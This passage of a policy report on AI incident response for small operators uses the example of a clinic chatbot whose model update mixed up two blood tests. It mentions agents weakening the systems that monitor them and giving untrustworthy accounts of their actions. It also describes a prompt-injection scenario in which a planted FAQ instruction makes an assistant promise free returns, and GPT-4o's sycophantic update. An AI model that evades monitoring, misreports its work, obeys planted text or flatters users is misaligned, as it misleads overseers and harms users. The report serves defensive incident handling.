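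Workshop participants also found incidents hard to reproduce, because a model can give different outputs under similar conditions. An investigator who asks the patient's question once and gets good advice can't conclude that the patient misremembered.

Containing an agent may require withdrawing its access to several connected services, as well as isolating a computer. When the accountant's agent paid a fraudster, switching off her laptop would have left the agent running on its vendor's servers, still able to use her inbox and bank account. She would have had to withdraw its access to each service and ask the bank to hold any pending payments. Participants warned that agents may fail faster than people can react, which is a good reason to set a payment limit in advance.

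Suppliers may hold the records an investigator needs, so participants wanted contracts to cover audit rights, notification and the preservation of evidence, ExecutiveGov reports. A clinic that pays $60 a month for a chatbot has no bargaining power, so a sector association or a response body would have to negotiate standard terms for it. When an incident involves an agent, investigators have a second source of evidence, because the customer's email, cloud and other services keep separate logs even when a vendor holds the agent's own record, according to TechRadar. TechRadar also advises investigators to treat an agent's account of its actions as an unverified claim, because agents have sometimes weakened the systems that monitor them.

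MeriTalk reports a further tension between keeping prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. For example, if the clinic's assistant has 40 conversations a day and gives the bad advice in one out of 2,000, it does so about once every 50 days. If the vendor deletes transcripts after 30 days, there is a 55% chance on any given day that no example of the fault remains. Keeping them for 90 days reduces this to about 17%, but means storing 3,600 conversations, many of them about people's health.

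A reasonable compromise for the clinic would be to have the vendor encrypt the transcripts and delete them after 90 days, but stop deleting them as soon as somebody reports an incident. The response body would receive only the conversations that bear on the case, without names. Removing too much detail can prevent the investigator from reproducing the fault, because the patient's age or the name of her medicine may have triggered the bad answer. The vendor should keep a sealed original, and the investigator should check that the fault still occurs in the edited version.

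Besides the two-part update to its incident response guide, NIST may extend its log management guide, SP 800-92, to cover model lifecycle events and the evidence needed for investigations. The workshop collected practitioners' experience and did not measure how often each problem occurs, but its findings suggest that small operators most need Part B, on misuse and malfunction. NIST has not yet committed to writing it.

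### What Japan's guide assumes

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) is a starting point for organisations that can't wait for guidance from NIST. The institute, a public body, keeps NIST's incident response cycle and adds two measures of how ready an organisation is. Observability is how well staff can follow an AI system's internal state, the basis for its decisions and the flow of data through it. Controllability is how far they can limit the effects of its behaviour when something goes wrong.

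An organisation that can neither see why its AI system gave an answer nor switch the system off is in what the institute calls the "unmanaged" state. The clinic is slightly better off because it can switch its assistant off, but it cannot see why the assistant gave a particular answer. The institute calls this "limited observation" and warns that it leads to overly broad shutdowns. If the clinic doesn't know which document caused the problem, it has to turn off the whole assistant, including the answers about opening hours.

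The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response (Summary Edition)* (2026) explains the procedure most clearly. While building a system, developers record its parts and register those that staff could stop separately. Once it is running, software compares the system's logs and alerts with those records to locate a fault. The software then stops the smallest part needed to contain the harm, for instance by disconnecting one source of documents. Another AI, which the institute calls an "Incident Judge", helps choose that part and improves with each incident.

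In one of the guide's invented scenarios, an attacker hides an instruction in a company's list of frequently asked questions, and its call-centre assistant starts telling customers that all returns are free. Customers flood the warehouse with returns. The developer says the model is working normally, and the firm that adapted it finds nothing unusual in its training logs. The company cannot work out who is responsible and suspends the assistant. In the better version of the scenario, software detects the altered text at once and switches to a clean copy.

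The better version requires a lot of preparation. The institute writes mainly for organisations with a chief AI officer, a chief information security officer or a response team. It expects suppliers to share detailed records of their components, and it wants vendors to build in the controls from the design stage. The Japanese edition, *AI-IRS AI インシデントレスポンス・アプローチブック* (2026), also calls for a continuing budget and cites a benchmark in which incident response takes 10% to 15% of cybersecurity spending. The institute says small organisations can use the guide within realistic limits, but it has in mind places where an IT administrator looks after AI along with everything else, and the clinic has no IT administrator.

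There is also little evidence that automatic containment and repair would work. The institute presents this as a future prospect and says that its guide is not a list of best practices. In one scenario, the software finishes the repair before anyone gets involved, which would be risky for a system that gives medical advice. If the AI stopped the wrong component, the real fault could continue while everyone believed it had been contained.

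Before buying, a small operator can still use the guide to ask a vendor whether it records which documents and instructions the assistant used for each answer, and whether it can turn off one document or topic without turning off the rest. The institute also suggests a fallback mode in which the assistant carries on without its documents. That might suit a shop, but a medical assistant without its leaflets would answer from what the model learned in training, so the clinic's fallback should be a fixed message and a phone number.

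### A remote investigation at the clinic

The receptionist calls the response body at ten past four on a Monday. The investigators can do everything by phone and over the internet, because the only thing they need from the building is the doctors' knowledge of their patients.

The handler asks her to save a screenshot of the conversation, switch the assistant off, and leave its documents alone even if one looks suspicious. The handler then calls the vendor, which stops deleting transcripts and, before changing anything, copies the full conversation, the assistant's instructions, its documents and their search index, the name of the model version, and the settings that control how much its answers vary.

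The vendor offers to go back to last month's settings instead of leaving the assistant off. This would be more convenient for patients, but nobody knows yet whether the settings caused the problem. If a leaflet is the cause, last month's settings with the same leaflet will produce the same advice. Blocking questions about medicines is also unreliable at this stage, because a filter for the word "tablets" will miss a question about "my amlodipine". The clinic can manage by phone for a while, so the assistant stays off.

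The website now shows the clinic's phone number. If all 40 daily conversations become four-minute calls, the receptionist will have two hours and 40 minutes of extra work a day, which she can manage for about a week with some help.

Switching the assistant off does not help patients who have already read the bad advice, so the vendor searches the past 90 days of transcripts. It finds 22 conversations about blood-pressure tablets and blood tests, two of which contain the advice. One was with the woman who fainted. The other patient gave no name, so the receptionist checks who had a blood test booked that week, and a doctor calls them that evening.

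The investigators then consider the possible causes, starting with an attack because an intruder might still have access.

| Possible cause | What the investigators check | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The vendor's login and change records, and any hidden text in the documents or the conversation | A change that nobody at the clinic or the vendor made, or an answer that follows a planted instruction |
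| Configuration | The instructions and settings before and after the first bad answer | The old settings give good answers when everything else stays the same |
| Data | The documents the assistant retrieved for that answer | The bad answers stop when the investigators remove one document |
| Model update | The provider's version history, and answers from the old and new versions | The new version makes the mistake more often than the old one |
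| Long-standing flaw in the model | All of the above | The mistake occurs at a similar rate whatever the investigators change |

The security analyst finds no sign of an intruder or a planted instruction, and the settings have not changed for a year. But the assistant had retrieved a leaflet about a special hormone test, and the provider had moved the vendor to a new model version four months earlier. An AI specialist sets up a copy of the assistant and runs the patient's exact conversation on it 300 times for each combination of leaflet and version.

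| | With the hormone-test leaflet | Without the leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Old model version | 0 bad answers in 300 | 0 bad answers in 300 |
| New model version | 24 bad answers in 300 | 0 bad answers in 300 |

The leaflet the clinic uploaded is accurate. Doctors do sometimes ask patients to stop certain blood-pressure tablets before that hormone test. The old version distinguished the two kinds of test, but the new one confuses them 8% of the time. The vendor changed nothing, and the provider may have released a version that was better overall. The clinic, the vendor and the provider could each truthfully say that their own part was normal, as the companies did in the Japanese scenario.

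The investigators could find this only because the old version was still available, since the vendor's transcripts did not go back far enough to show how that version answered. The specialist therefore asks the provider to keep the old version running until the case closes, to confirm which version answered the patient, and to say whether anything else changed on its side, such as a safety filter. If the provider refuses, the body will need the legal powers discussed earlier. Without the old version, the body could still show that the leaflet was involved, but could record the update only as a probable cause.

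US agencies now give developers similar advice. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend preserving a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the environment it ran in, as far as an investigation needs them. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot, because withdrawing an old version of the model can destroy evidence.

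### How many tests are enough

Suppose one in 160 of the clinic's conversations is about blood-pressure tablets and blood tests, and the assistant gives bad advice in 8% of those. The fault then appears in one in 2,000 conversations (160 / 0.08).

If each conversation goes wrong with probability p, the chance that n test conversations all go right is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

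1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a fault appears in an average of one in 2,000 conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in 200 conversations is 9.5%. A tester could therefore spend a day on 200 ordinary conversations, find nothing wrong, and learn very little about whether the fault exists.

If a fault appears in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of missing it in all n test conversations is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault, the tester needs ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) conversations, which is roughly 3 / p for rare faults. For a fault that appears in 1 in 2,000 conversations, that is 5,990 conversations.

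| How often the fault appears | Chance of seeing it in 200 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 in 100 | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| 1 in 100 | 87% | 299 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 9.5% | About 6,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1% | About 60,000 |

The first row shows the rate when the specialist repeats the patient's own question. With the patient's exact words, 36 runs are enough, but with random ordinary conversations the specialist would need about 6,000. This difference is the main practical reason to ask callers for the exact text.

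Showing that a repair has worked takes many more tests. Suppose the vendor changes the assistant's instructions, and 6,000 ordinary test conversations then produce no failures. At 95% confidence, this rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 2,000, which was the rate before the repair. The fault has probably become rarer, but the tests don't show by how much. If it still appeared in 1 in 3,000 conversations, there would be a 14% chance of seeing no failures in 6,000.

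To show that the fault is at least ten times rarer, the vendor has to rule out rates above 1 in 20,000, which takes about 60,000 runs without a failure. The vendor is likely to get that result only if the repair has made the fault much more than ten times rarer. If the fault were exactly ten times rarer, 60,000 runs would contain three failures on average, and the chance of seeing none would be only 5%. If it were a hundred times rarer, the chance would be 74%.

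Testing only the question that went wrong takes far fewer runs. About 375 runs without an error would show that the error rate on that question had fallen from 8% to below 0.8%, also a tenfold improvement. But this test can't show whether the new instructions have made the assistant worse at answering questions about insulin. A sensible plan would combine several hundred runs on the original question, in different wordings, with a broader set of questions about other medicines.

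All these figures assume that the test conversations are independent of one another and representative of real ones, and either assumption can easily be wrong. If the vendor's system stores its first answer and returns it whenever someone repeats the question, 6,000 runs of that question count as only one. If staff write the test questions, they will probably spell the medicines correctly and ask about one thing at a time, while patients make typing mistakes and mention several problems at once. The provider might also change the model halfway through the test. The specialist can turn off stored answers, use real questions with the names removed, and record the model version for every run, but the accuracy of the figures will still depend on how closely the sample matches real conversations.

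Somebody also has to mark the answers. At ten seconds each, marking 6,000 answers takes about 17 hours and marking 60,000 takes about 167, over five times the 30 hours for an average case in the budget described earlier. Another AI model can do most of the marking if a doctor checks a sample of its decisions. If the model catches only four out of five bad answers, the specialist needs about 7,500 runs instead of 6,000 to have the same chance of finding the fault.

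### Deciding to restart

A single clinic can't practically test a repair by waiting to see what happens with real patients. At 40 conversations a day, it would need 150 days to reach 6,000 conversations and more than four years to reach 60,000. A vendor with 100 similar clinics could collect 60,000 in 15 days, provided that they all use the same version and similar documents, but it would be testing its repair on patients.

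The clinic can avoid most of this by giving the assistant less to do. The vendor removes the hormone-test leaflet and limits the assistant to opening hours, appointments and directions. Any question that mentions a medicine, symptom or test gets a fixed request to call the clinic. The vendor still has to test whether medical questions, including misspelled ones, get past the filter, but it no longer has to prove that the model gives good advice about tablets. Patients lose a convenient service, which is a reasonable trade-off for a clinic this small.

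According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies advise developers to confirm that monitoring, logging, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent, and to resume training, testing or deployment only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. A doctor at the clinic could make the equivalent checks in half an hour by asking the assistant about five medicines to confirm that it gives the fixed message each time, checking whether the vendor has saved those conversations, and testing the off button. The vendor also agrees to tell the clinic before changing the model version again.

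Sometimes the investigators won't find the cause. The clinic could still restart the assistant if it were limited to tasks that can do little harm. Restarting one that gives advice about doses would be much harder to justify, however many tests it had passed.

### The cost of switching off

The clinic could switch off its assistant with little disruption because patients could call instead. Other operators depend more heavily on their AI systems. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in essential services such as energy and health care, argues that researchers often assume they can test systems offline and examine the models. Operators have to keep these services running with models that only the vendor controls.

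Thapa and colleagues' main example is an assistant that helps staff run an electricity grid. Somebody corrupts a document or update the assistant relies on, and it recommends an unsafe switching operation that looks like normal procedure. A tired operator accepts it. Containment then takes longer because other tools reuse the same wrong information and it is unclear how responsibility is divided between the vendor and the operator. Thapa and colleagues recommend preparing for this by limiting what the AI can do, requiring human approval for some actions, and having a safe fallback and a way to return to an earlier version.

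Hospitals can face a harder choice, because switching off a faulty tool can also delay care. Suppose a tool moves scans with suspected brain bleeds to the front of the queue, so that a radiologist reads them within ten minutes instead of 70. One night it misses a bleed, and the patient waits the full 70 minutes. Without the tool, every patient with a bleed would wait that long. The hospital would probably do better to keep it running, warn radiologists that a scan without a flag may still be urgent, and call in another radiologist to shorten the queue. This reasoning would not hold if doctors also used the tool to decide which patients had no bleed and could go home, because a missed bleed might then go untreated.

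Whoever decides whether to shut the system down should compare the harm it may do if it keeps running with the harm people may suffer without it, including from mistakes by overworked staff. Handlers at the response body can help assess the first harm because they know how similar systems have failed. They know much less about the second. For example, they can't tell from a phone call whether a hospital has a spare radiologist at night.

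For this reason, the person in charge of the affected service should normally decide, with advice from the body. At the hospital, that would be the senior doctor on duty; in a council's benefits office, it would be the manager. If stopping the system would cause little harm, as at the clinic, any member of staff should be able to stop it without asking first. Restarting it should always require agreement from someone responsible for the people at risk. The vendor should not make that decision alone, since it may lose income each day the system is off. When a fault affects many customers, the vendor may have to suspend the product for all of them, but it should first find out whether any of them, such as a hospital, would be in danger without it.

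Larger organisations can spread these decisions among several specialists. The City of San José's template for public agencies advises staff who are unsure what kind of event they face to contact the head of the AI response team, the chief information security officer and the attorney's office. A small operator has none of these, so the response body's duty handler has to fill the first two roles and know when the caller needs a lawyer.

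Brennen recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before anyone uses it, setting out what to do with the system during the weeks it may take to find the cause of an incident. The clinic's plan could list, on half a page, who may switch the assistant off, what patients will see, who will answer the phone, how long the staff can manage, and which doctor can turn it back on. The hospital should also practise its plan by working without the tool for a quiet morning, with extra radiologists on duty, to see how quickly they can read the scans.

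## Warning others who use the same system

The clinic's assistant no longer answers questions about medicines, but the model version that confused the two blood tests is still running, and other clinics may have given it the same leaflet. Vendors build many products on a few commercial models, so a single change by a provider can reach thousands of small operators on the same day, and most of them won't know about it.

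### Telling a local fault from a shared one

Suppose 600 clinics have assistants that use both the new model version and the hormone-test leaflet. As before, each assistant has 40 conversations a day and gives the bad advice in one out of 2,000. Suppose also that one bad answer in 20 leads somebody to call the response body. A single clinic would produce a bad answer every 50 days and a call every 1,000 days, or nearly three years. Together, the 600 clinics would produce 12 bad answers a day and about four calls a week.

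A doctor who comes across one bad answer can't tell from her own records whether other clinics are affected. She can repeat the question on her own assistant but not on another clinic's. Her vendor could compare its customers, but it may treat each complaint as a separate support request, and the 600 clinics may use several vendors. The provider has all the traffic but doesn't know what the right medical advice was.

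The response body can compare a new report with earlier ones if its handlers record the same details each time. A handler searches earlier cases for the same vendor, model version, documents and kind of mistake. Handlers need a standard description for each kind of mistake, since "it told her to stop her amlodipine" and "wrong information about a blood test" may describe the same fault.

| What the reports have in common | Likely source | Whom to call first |
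|---|---|---|
| One vendor's product, with different model versions | The vendor's instructions or filters | The vendor |
| One model version, with different vendors | A change by the provider | The provider |
| One document, with different vendors and versions | The document | Whoever published it |
| Only the kind of mistake | Separate faults, or a weakness that many models share | Nobody until the specialists have run tests |

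The clinics' reports would fit two rows at once, because the fault needs both the new version and the leaflet.

A popular model will turn up in many reports because many people use it. Suppose 40% of the assistants in the constituency run on one model, and the body receives ten reports of wrong medical advice. If the choice of model made no difference, six or more of the ten would still involve that model about 17% of the time, and nine or more about once in 600 times. Even nine reports wouldn't prove that the model is at fault, because a body that compares hundreds of combinations of models and mistakes will find a few striking coincidences. News coverage can also prompt a burst of calls about one product. A cluster is a good reason to test whether the fault is real.

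Reports about ordinary software are easier to link than reports about AI. Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for software flaws, checks incoming reports and removes duplicates, according to Mondaq, and two reports about the same line of code are fairly easy to match. AI incident reports don't yet have an agreed format, though a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, would define their data elements. According to a NIST presentation, the drafters have studied the software vulnerability system and American schemes for reporting faulty medical devices and unsafe consumer products. The device and product schemes are probably better models for a response body, because they take reports from people who know what went wrong but not why.

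### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it excessively agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied by celebrating hunger. The timeline below comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

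| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded from two days of feedback that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | Began returning everyone to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours |
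| Friday 2 May | Published a detailed account |

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like agreement. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. Results from automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

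OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Only OpenAI could change the standing instructions for all of them or restore the old version. A charity whose volunteers used ChatGPT to draft replies to distressed callers could have written its own instructions or stopped using it, if anyone there had known about the problem. OpenAI had not announced the change in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so the charity would have had no date to check its drafts against.

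A public warning would probably have prevented little of the harm. OpenAI was not sure until Sunday. A response body that reached the same conclusion that evening could have issued a warning at most two days before the full rollback, when most of its callers' offices were closed.

A public response body could have been more useful afterwards. OpenAI did not advise organisations, in either of its accounts, to review the model's answers from 24 to 29 April. A public body could have sent a short notice advising the charity to reread its drafts from those days. Both accounts are also about ChatGPT, so a school using another company's homework helper, built on some version of GPT-4o, would still have wondered whether it was affected. A response body could have asked OpenAI and published the answer.

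The software developer Simon Willison had called the first account relatively thin. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) compared the second to a good report on a service outage, except that the incident was a bug in an AI's personality. A provider can explain such a fault in detail when it chooses to. The fault affecting the clinics would need a response body far more, because it had been running for four months without anyone at the provider noticing.

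### Coordinating with the provider

Back at the response body, a search of old cases turns up three more clinics whose assistants have given similar advice about blood tests.

The specialist first confirms the pattern. She sets up a copy of a second clinic's assistant, with that clinic's own documents, and asks the original patient's question 300 times. It gives the bad advice 21 times, but never does so after she removes the leaflet. A third clinic's assistant, which runs on the same version but never had the leaflet, answers correctly all 300 times. She can now say with some confidence who is at risk.

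On the same day, she sends the provider and the vendors the exact question, the leaflet, the version name, the settings and her counts. She asks the provider whether it can reproduce the fault and whether vendors can go back to the old version. Gekker and colleagues list other steps that only a provider can take, such as retraining the model, cutting off access to it or restricting what an agent can do.

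Getting an answer may be difficult. In July 2026 CISA and four allied agencies published advice for software suppliers on handling reports of flaws, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). It recommends acknowledging a report within two or three business days and keeping such reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them. The advice draws on CISA's own experience. In May a researcher who had found the agency's cloud keys in a public code repository sent nine emails without getting a reply, and CISA learned of the problem only when a reporter called. When patients are stopping their tablets, even three business days is too long to wait, so the body should phone, expect a reply within hours, and go ahead with its warning if none comes.

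Next, everyone has to agree on who may see what. Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol for this, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, the international association of response teams. Whoever supplies information chooses its label, and recipients must ask the supplier before sharing it more widely than the label allows.

| Label | Who may see the information | Example from the clinics' case |
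|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the people who receive it directly | A transcript in which a patient describes her illness |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | The provider's notes on how it trained the new version |
| AMBER | Those people, and the organisation's clients who need it | A list of settings that vendors should check with their customers |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | An early warning to clinics and health-care response teams |
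| CLEAR | Anyone | The published advisory |

The difference between the two AMBER labels matters a lot to small operators, because a vendor may pass an AMBER warning to the clinics that use its product but must keep an AMBER+STRICT warning to its own staff. The labels have no legal force of their own. They are a convention that works because people who ignore them stop receiving information. A receptionist won't have heard of them, so anything she needs to act on should be labelled CLEAR. The body should also tell the provider at the outset that no label will stop the body from giving people instructions that protect them.

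The next step is to warn the affected clinics. If each call takes ten minutes, calling 600 clinics takes 100 hours, which is more than a week's work for two handlers. The vendors can remove the leaflet from every customer's assistant in an afternoon, so they should act first. The handlers can then call the clinics whose vendors don't reply, and check a sample of the others to confirm that the leaflet is gone.

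The body will be able to reach some patients only by publishing a warning. Over four months, the 600 assistants would have given the bad advice about 1,440 times. If the vendors delete transcripts after 90 days, they can find at most 1,080 of those conversations, which leaves around 360 patients whom nobody can trace.

One of the ten practices that the American agencies now recommend to agent developers is to share details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA. In September 2026 OpenAI adopted a framework for disclosing cases of misaligned behaviour before it has finished investigating them, and released details of six earlier cases, as reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. This is an improvement, although OpenAI's senior safety staff still decide which cases to investigate further. *The Crowd in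 the Machine* (2026) points out that a framework one company sets for itself differs from a standard shared by everyone an incident affects. It calls for a designated coordinator, a common definition of a reportable incident, preserved evidence, and agreed terms on which outsiders can examine that evidence.

Following up takes the longest. When the provider says it has corrected the model, the specialist repeats her tests on it before telling anyone to put the leaflet back. The July guidance warns suppliers against silent fixes, and the same advice suits model providers, because a clinic that never hears about the correction can't know which of its old conversations to check.

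### What existing arrangements offer small operators

CISA's January 2025 playbook is the best-known American procedure for sharing information about AI security. CISA wrote it for AI providers, developers and adopters, with input from about 150 specialists in two exercises hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI. It also sets out the legal protections for information that partners in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative share voluntarily.

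An organisation can ask to join by email, but members take part in joint planning for cyber defence, and a clinic has nobody to send. The protections are also uncertain because they depend on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress has extended only to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A defence bill that has passed the House would extend it through 2035. Even then, the law covers signs of cyber threats and ways to defend against them, so it would not cover a wrong answer about blood-pressure tablets.

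Small operators can at least read what CISA publishes. On 30 November 2026 it warned that attackers were using AI agents to speed up attacks on public bodies and critical infrastructure, and named several of the tools (MeriTalk, *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*). A council's IT provider could act on most of the alert's advice. But the alert only covers attackers who use AI, so it would not help a council whose own assistant misleads tenants.

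CISA may also offer less in future. Its new strategy focuses on the most essential infrastructure, and the agency is reviewing its services after losing roughly a third of its staff, according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026).

The Frontier Model Forum's arrangement is among AI developers. Its member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to share safety information with one another, and the Frontier Model Forum names the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They exchange three kinds of information:

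- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as who may be trying to break into or manipulate a model
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for instance by helping someone to build a biological weapon

Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, which include testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. The Frontier Model Forum keeps the scope narrow so that the people working on these risks get information they can use and competitors keep taking part. Its *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved their safety measures as a result. Nobody outside the Forum can check this because the exchange is confidential.

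The clinics' fault would probably not qualify, because the Forum reserves the agreement for the most serious and distinctive risks of frontier AI, although the first category mentions flaws that compromise a model's "intended functionality". A small operator benefits only when a shared jailbreak leads a provider to strengthen its model. The Forum plans to extend the exchange to non-members, beginning with other frontier AI companies. It is also exploring how to share information with governments, which might eventually give a response body access to it.

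The Shared AI Findings Exchange, which the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed in August 2026, looks more promising, at least as proposed. Its draft principles include confidential reports of incidents and near-misses, prompt notice to affected organisations, and governance that no single vendor controls, according to Muncaster. It might also publish reusable tests and recommended settings. A clinic's vendor could use these, though the clinic couldn't use them directly. A response body could also use them to check a popular assistant before anyone complained.

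### Writing the advisory

None of these arrangements produces a one-page notice that a receptionist can act on the same morning. The table compares what an advisory on the clinics' fault might contain with what an ordinary software vulnerability notice contains.

| Part | Text of the advisory | Equivalent in a software notice |
|---|---|---|
| Title and date | "Some clinic assistants wrongly tell patients to stop blood-pressure tablets. Issued 12 March." | A vulnerability number, and usually a severity score |
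| Affected versions | "Assistants that run on model version 3.2 and have the hormone-test leaflet. We found no errors in 300 tests of version 3.1." | A list of affected product versions |
| How to check | "Ask your vendor which version you have, and look for the leaflet among your documents. Don't rely on asking the assistant, because it usually answers correctly." | Compare the version number, or run a scanner |
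| What to do now | "Ask your vendor to save the assistant's recent conversations and settings, then remove the leaflet. If you can't reach the vendor today, switch the assistant off. Call any patient who saw the advice." | Install the patch, or use a workaround until there is one |
| What is uncertain | "We don't know whether other leaflets cause similar mistakes. We are testing 20 of them." | Often, whether attackers are already using the flaw |
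| Next update | "Noon on 15 March, even if we have nothing new to report." | Usually when the patch or the facts change |

An AI advisory differs most from a software notice in its instructions for checking whether a system is affected. Users can tell whether a program is vulnerable from its version number, but a receptionist who asked her assistant the patient's question ten times would have a 43% chance of getting ten good answers even if it had the fault. The advisory should therefore explain how to check for the conditions that produce the fault.

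A response body can give each case its own number so that vendors, clinics and later reports all refer to the same fault. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that when an agent misbehaves, there is no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish. Krell is right that an operator has nothing to install, but the GPT-4o rollback had much the same effect as a patch, and a case number can serve as the identifier.

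The July guidance advises software suppliers to publish advisories in a standard machine-readable format and never behind a paywall. The body could issue the clinics' advisory in two forms, one that vendors' software can match against customer records and a one-page version in plain language for everyone else.

### When to warn

Every day of waiting makes a warning more reliable but leaves more people at risk. Suppose the body has only two reports, hasn't tested anything yet, and puts the chance of a shared fault at 30%. If the fault is real, about 12 patients a day are getting the bad advice. Switching off the assistants at all 600 clinics would add about 1,600 hours of phone work a day, which is hard to justify on a 30% chance. Adding a line to each clinic's website that tells patients to call before changing any medicine would take ten minutes per clinic, or 100 hours in total, so that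 is worth asking for straight away. A stronger request can follow once the specialist has her results, which should take a day or two.

False alarms do lasting harm because a clinic that has received several pointless warnings may delete the next one. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that information shared among companies becomes a burden when it lacks context or clear relevance. A public body can limit the harm by sending warnings only to organisations that use the product, stating how sure it is, and withdrawing a mistaken warning as prominently as it issued it.

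A premature warning can also be unfair to a provider. If the body had named the new model version on the first day, vendors might have abandoned a version that was better overall because of one leaflet. A small AI company could lose most of its customers over such a mistake. The body should describe the combination that fails and give the provider a few hours to correct factual errors in the warning, but no veto over it. It should also compare the number of reports with the number of users, or the most popular model will tend to look the worst.

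The standard argument for keeping software flaws secret until there is a patch is that publishing them helps attackers. This is a minor concern with most model-behaviour incidents, since nobody can make money from knowing that an assistant confuses two blood tests. But it is a serious one if a particular sentence in an email reliably gets an agent to pay an invoice. The body can then publish the symptoms and interim steps, such as requiring a person to approve each payment, and give the sentence only to vendors and providers.

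### Guidance, exercises and training

A warning works better if the clinic already knows which product it has and who can switch it off. In June 2026, the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States urged leaders to get the basics right, limit access to important systems and test their response plans, according to The National Law Review's *Five Eyes Issue “Call to Action” to Protect Against AI Cyber Threats* (2026). That is sensible advice for an organisation with a security department, but a clinic would get more use from one recommendation in the agencies' October guidance on the cost of using AI. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports that the guidance advises critical infrastructure operators to keep manual fallbacks ready in case AI becomes unavailable. A response body could turn this recommendation into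 one page for each sector, with a space for the vendor's phone number.

Exercises can show whether anybody has read the page. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* was meant to find out how government and industry could share information on AI security incidents, and NIST is planning exercises through a new community of interest, MeriTalk reports. Both are for specialists, but a clinic could run its own exercise in 20 minutes over lunch. A doctor reads out a made-up warning about the assistant, and the receptionist has to find the model version, save the recent conversations and switch the assistant off. This could reveal problems the clinic needs to fix, such as the only person with the password being on maternity leave.

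The body should also send every organisation a test warning once a year and ask for a reply. If 420 of the 600 clinics answer, it has 180 addresses to correct before a real incident. Training can be modest. Receptionists need to know how to save a conversation and whom to call, and vendors' support staff need to recognise a complaint that may concern other customers.

### When the provider is abroad

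Most small operators depend on models from another country. Suppose the 600 clinics are in New Zealand and the provider is in California. When the specialist calls at ten on a Monday morning, it is Sunday afternoon at the provider's office, so she needs a contact who answers at weekends. If nobody answers, she needs a public body in the United States that can press the company to respond. CAISI would be the closest match, but its job does not include handling complaints from foreign clinics.

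*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a network of national coordinators to fill this kind of gap. The EU's AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute and similar bodies would coordinate within their own jurisdictions, use a common format for reports, and recognise one another's procedures. The American part would start as a voluntary pilot because no US agency has the power to demand the reports. The proposed working groups cover cyber threats, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models, so bad advice from a clinic's AI assistant would need a separate group.

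Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a simpler approach at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October 2026. Countries in a small, voluntary pilot would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Wong also said most knowledge about the safety of AI models comes from their developers, although the governments and businesses that use them see serious failures and near-misses too, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*. If the pilot goes ahead and accepts reports from users, it would suit small operators better than any scheme limited to developers.

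Until then, response bodies can share a lot of information informally. The New Zealand specialist can send her Irish counterpart the question, the leaflet, the version name and her counts without sending any patient data. The Irish body then has to rerun the tests with Irish leaflets, because a fault that depends on the wording of one document may disappear or get worse with another.

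## Judging whether the body helps

After a year or two, a response body's funders will want to know whether it helps. The number of reports it has received is a poor guide, though it is the easiest figure to give them. If reports rise from 2,000 in one year to 3,000 in the next, AI systems may be causing more harm, more small operators may trust the body enough to call, or a new law may require organisations to report incidents they used to keep to themselves.

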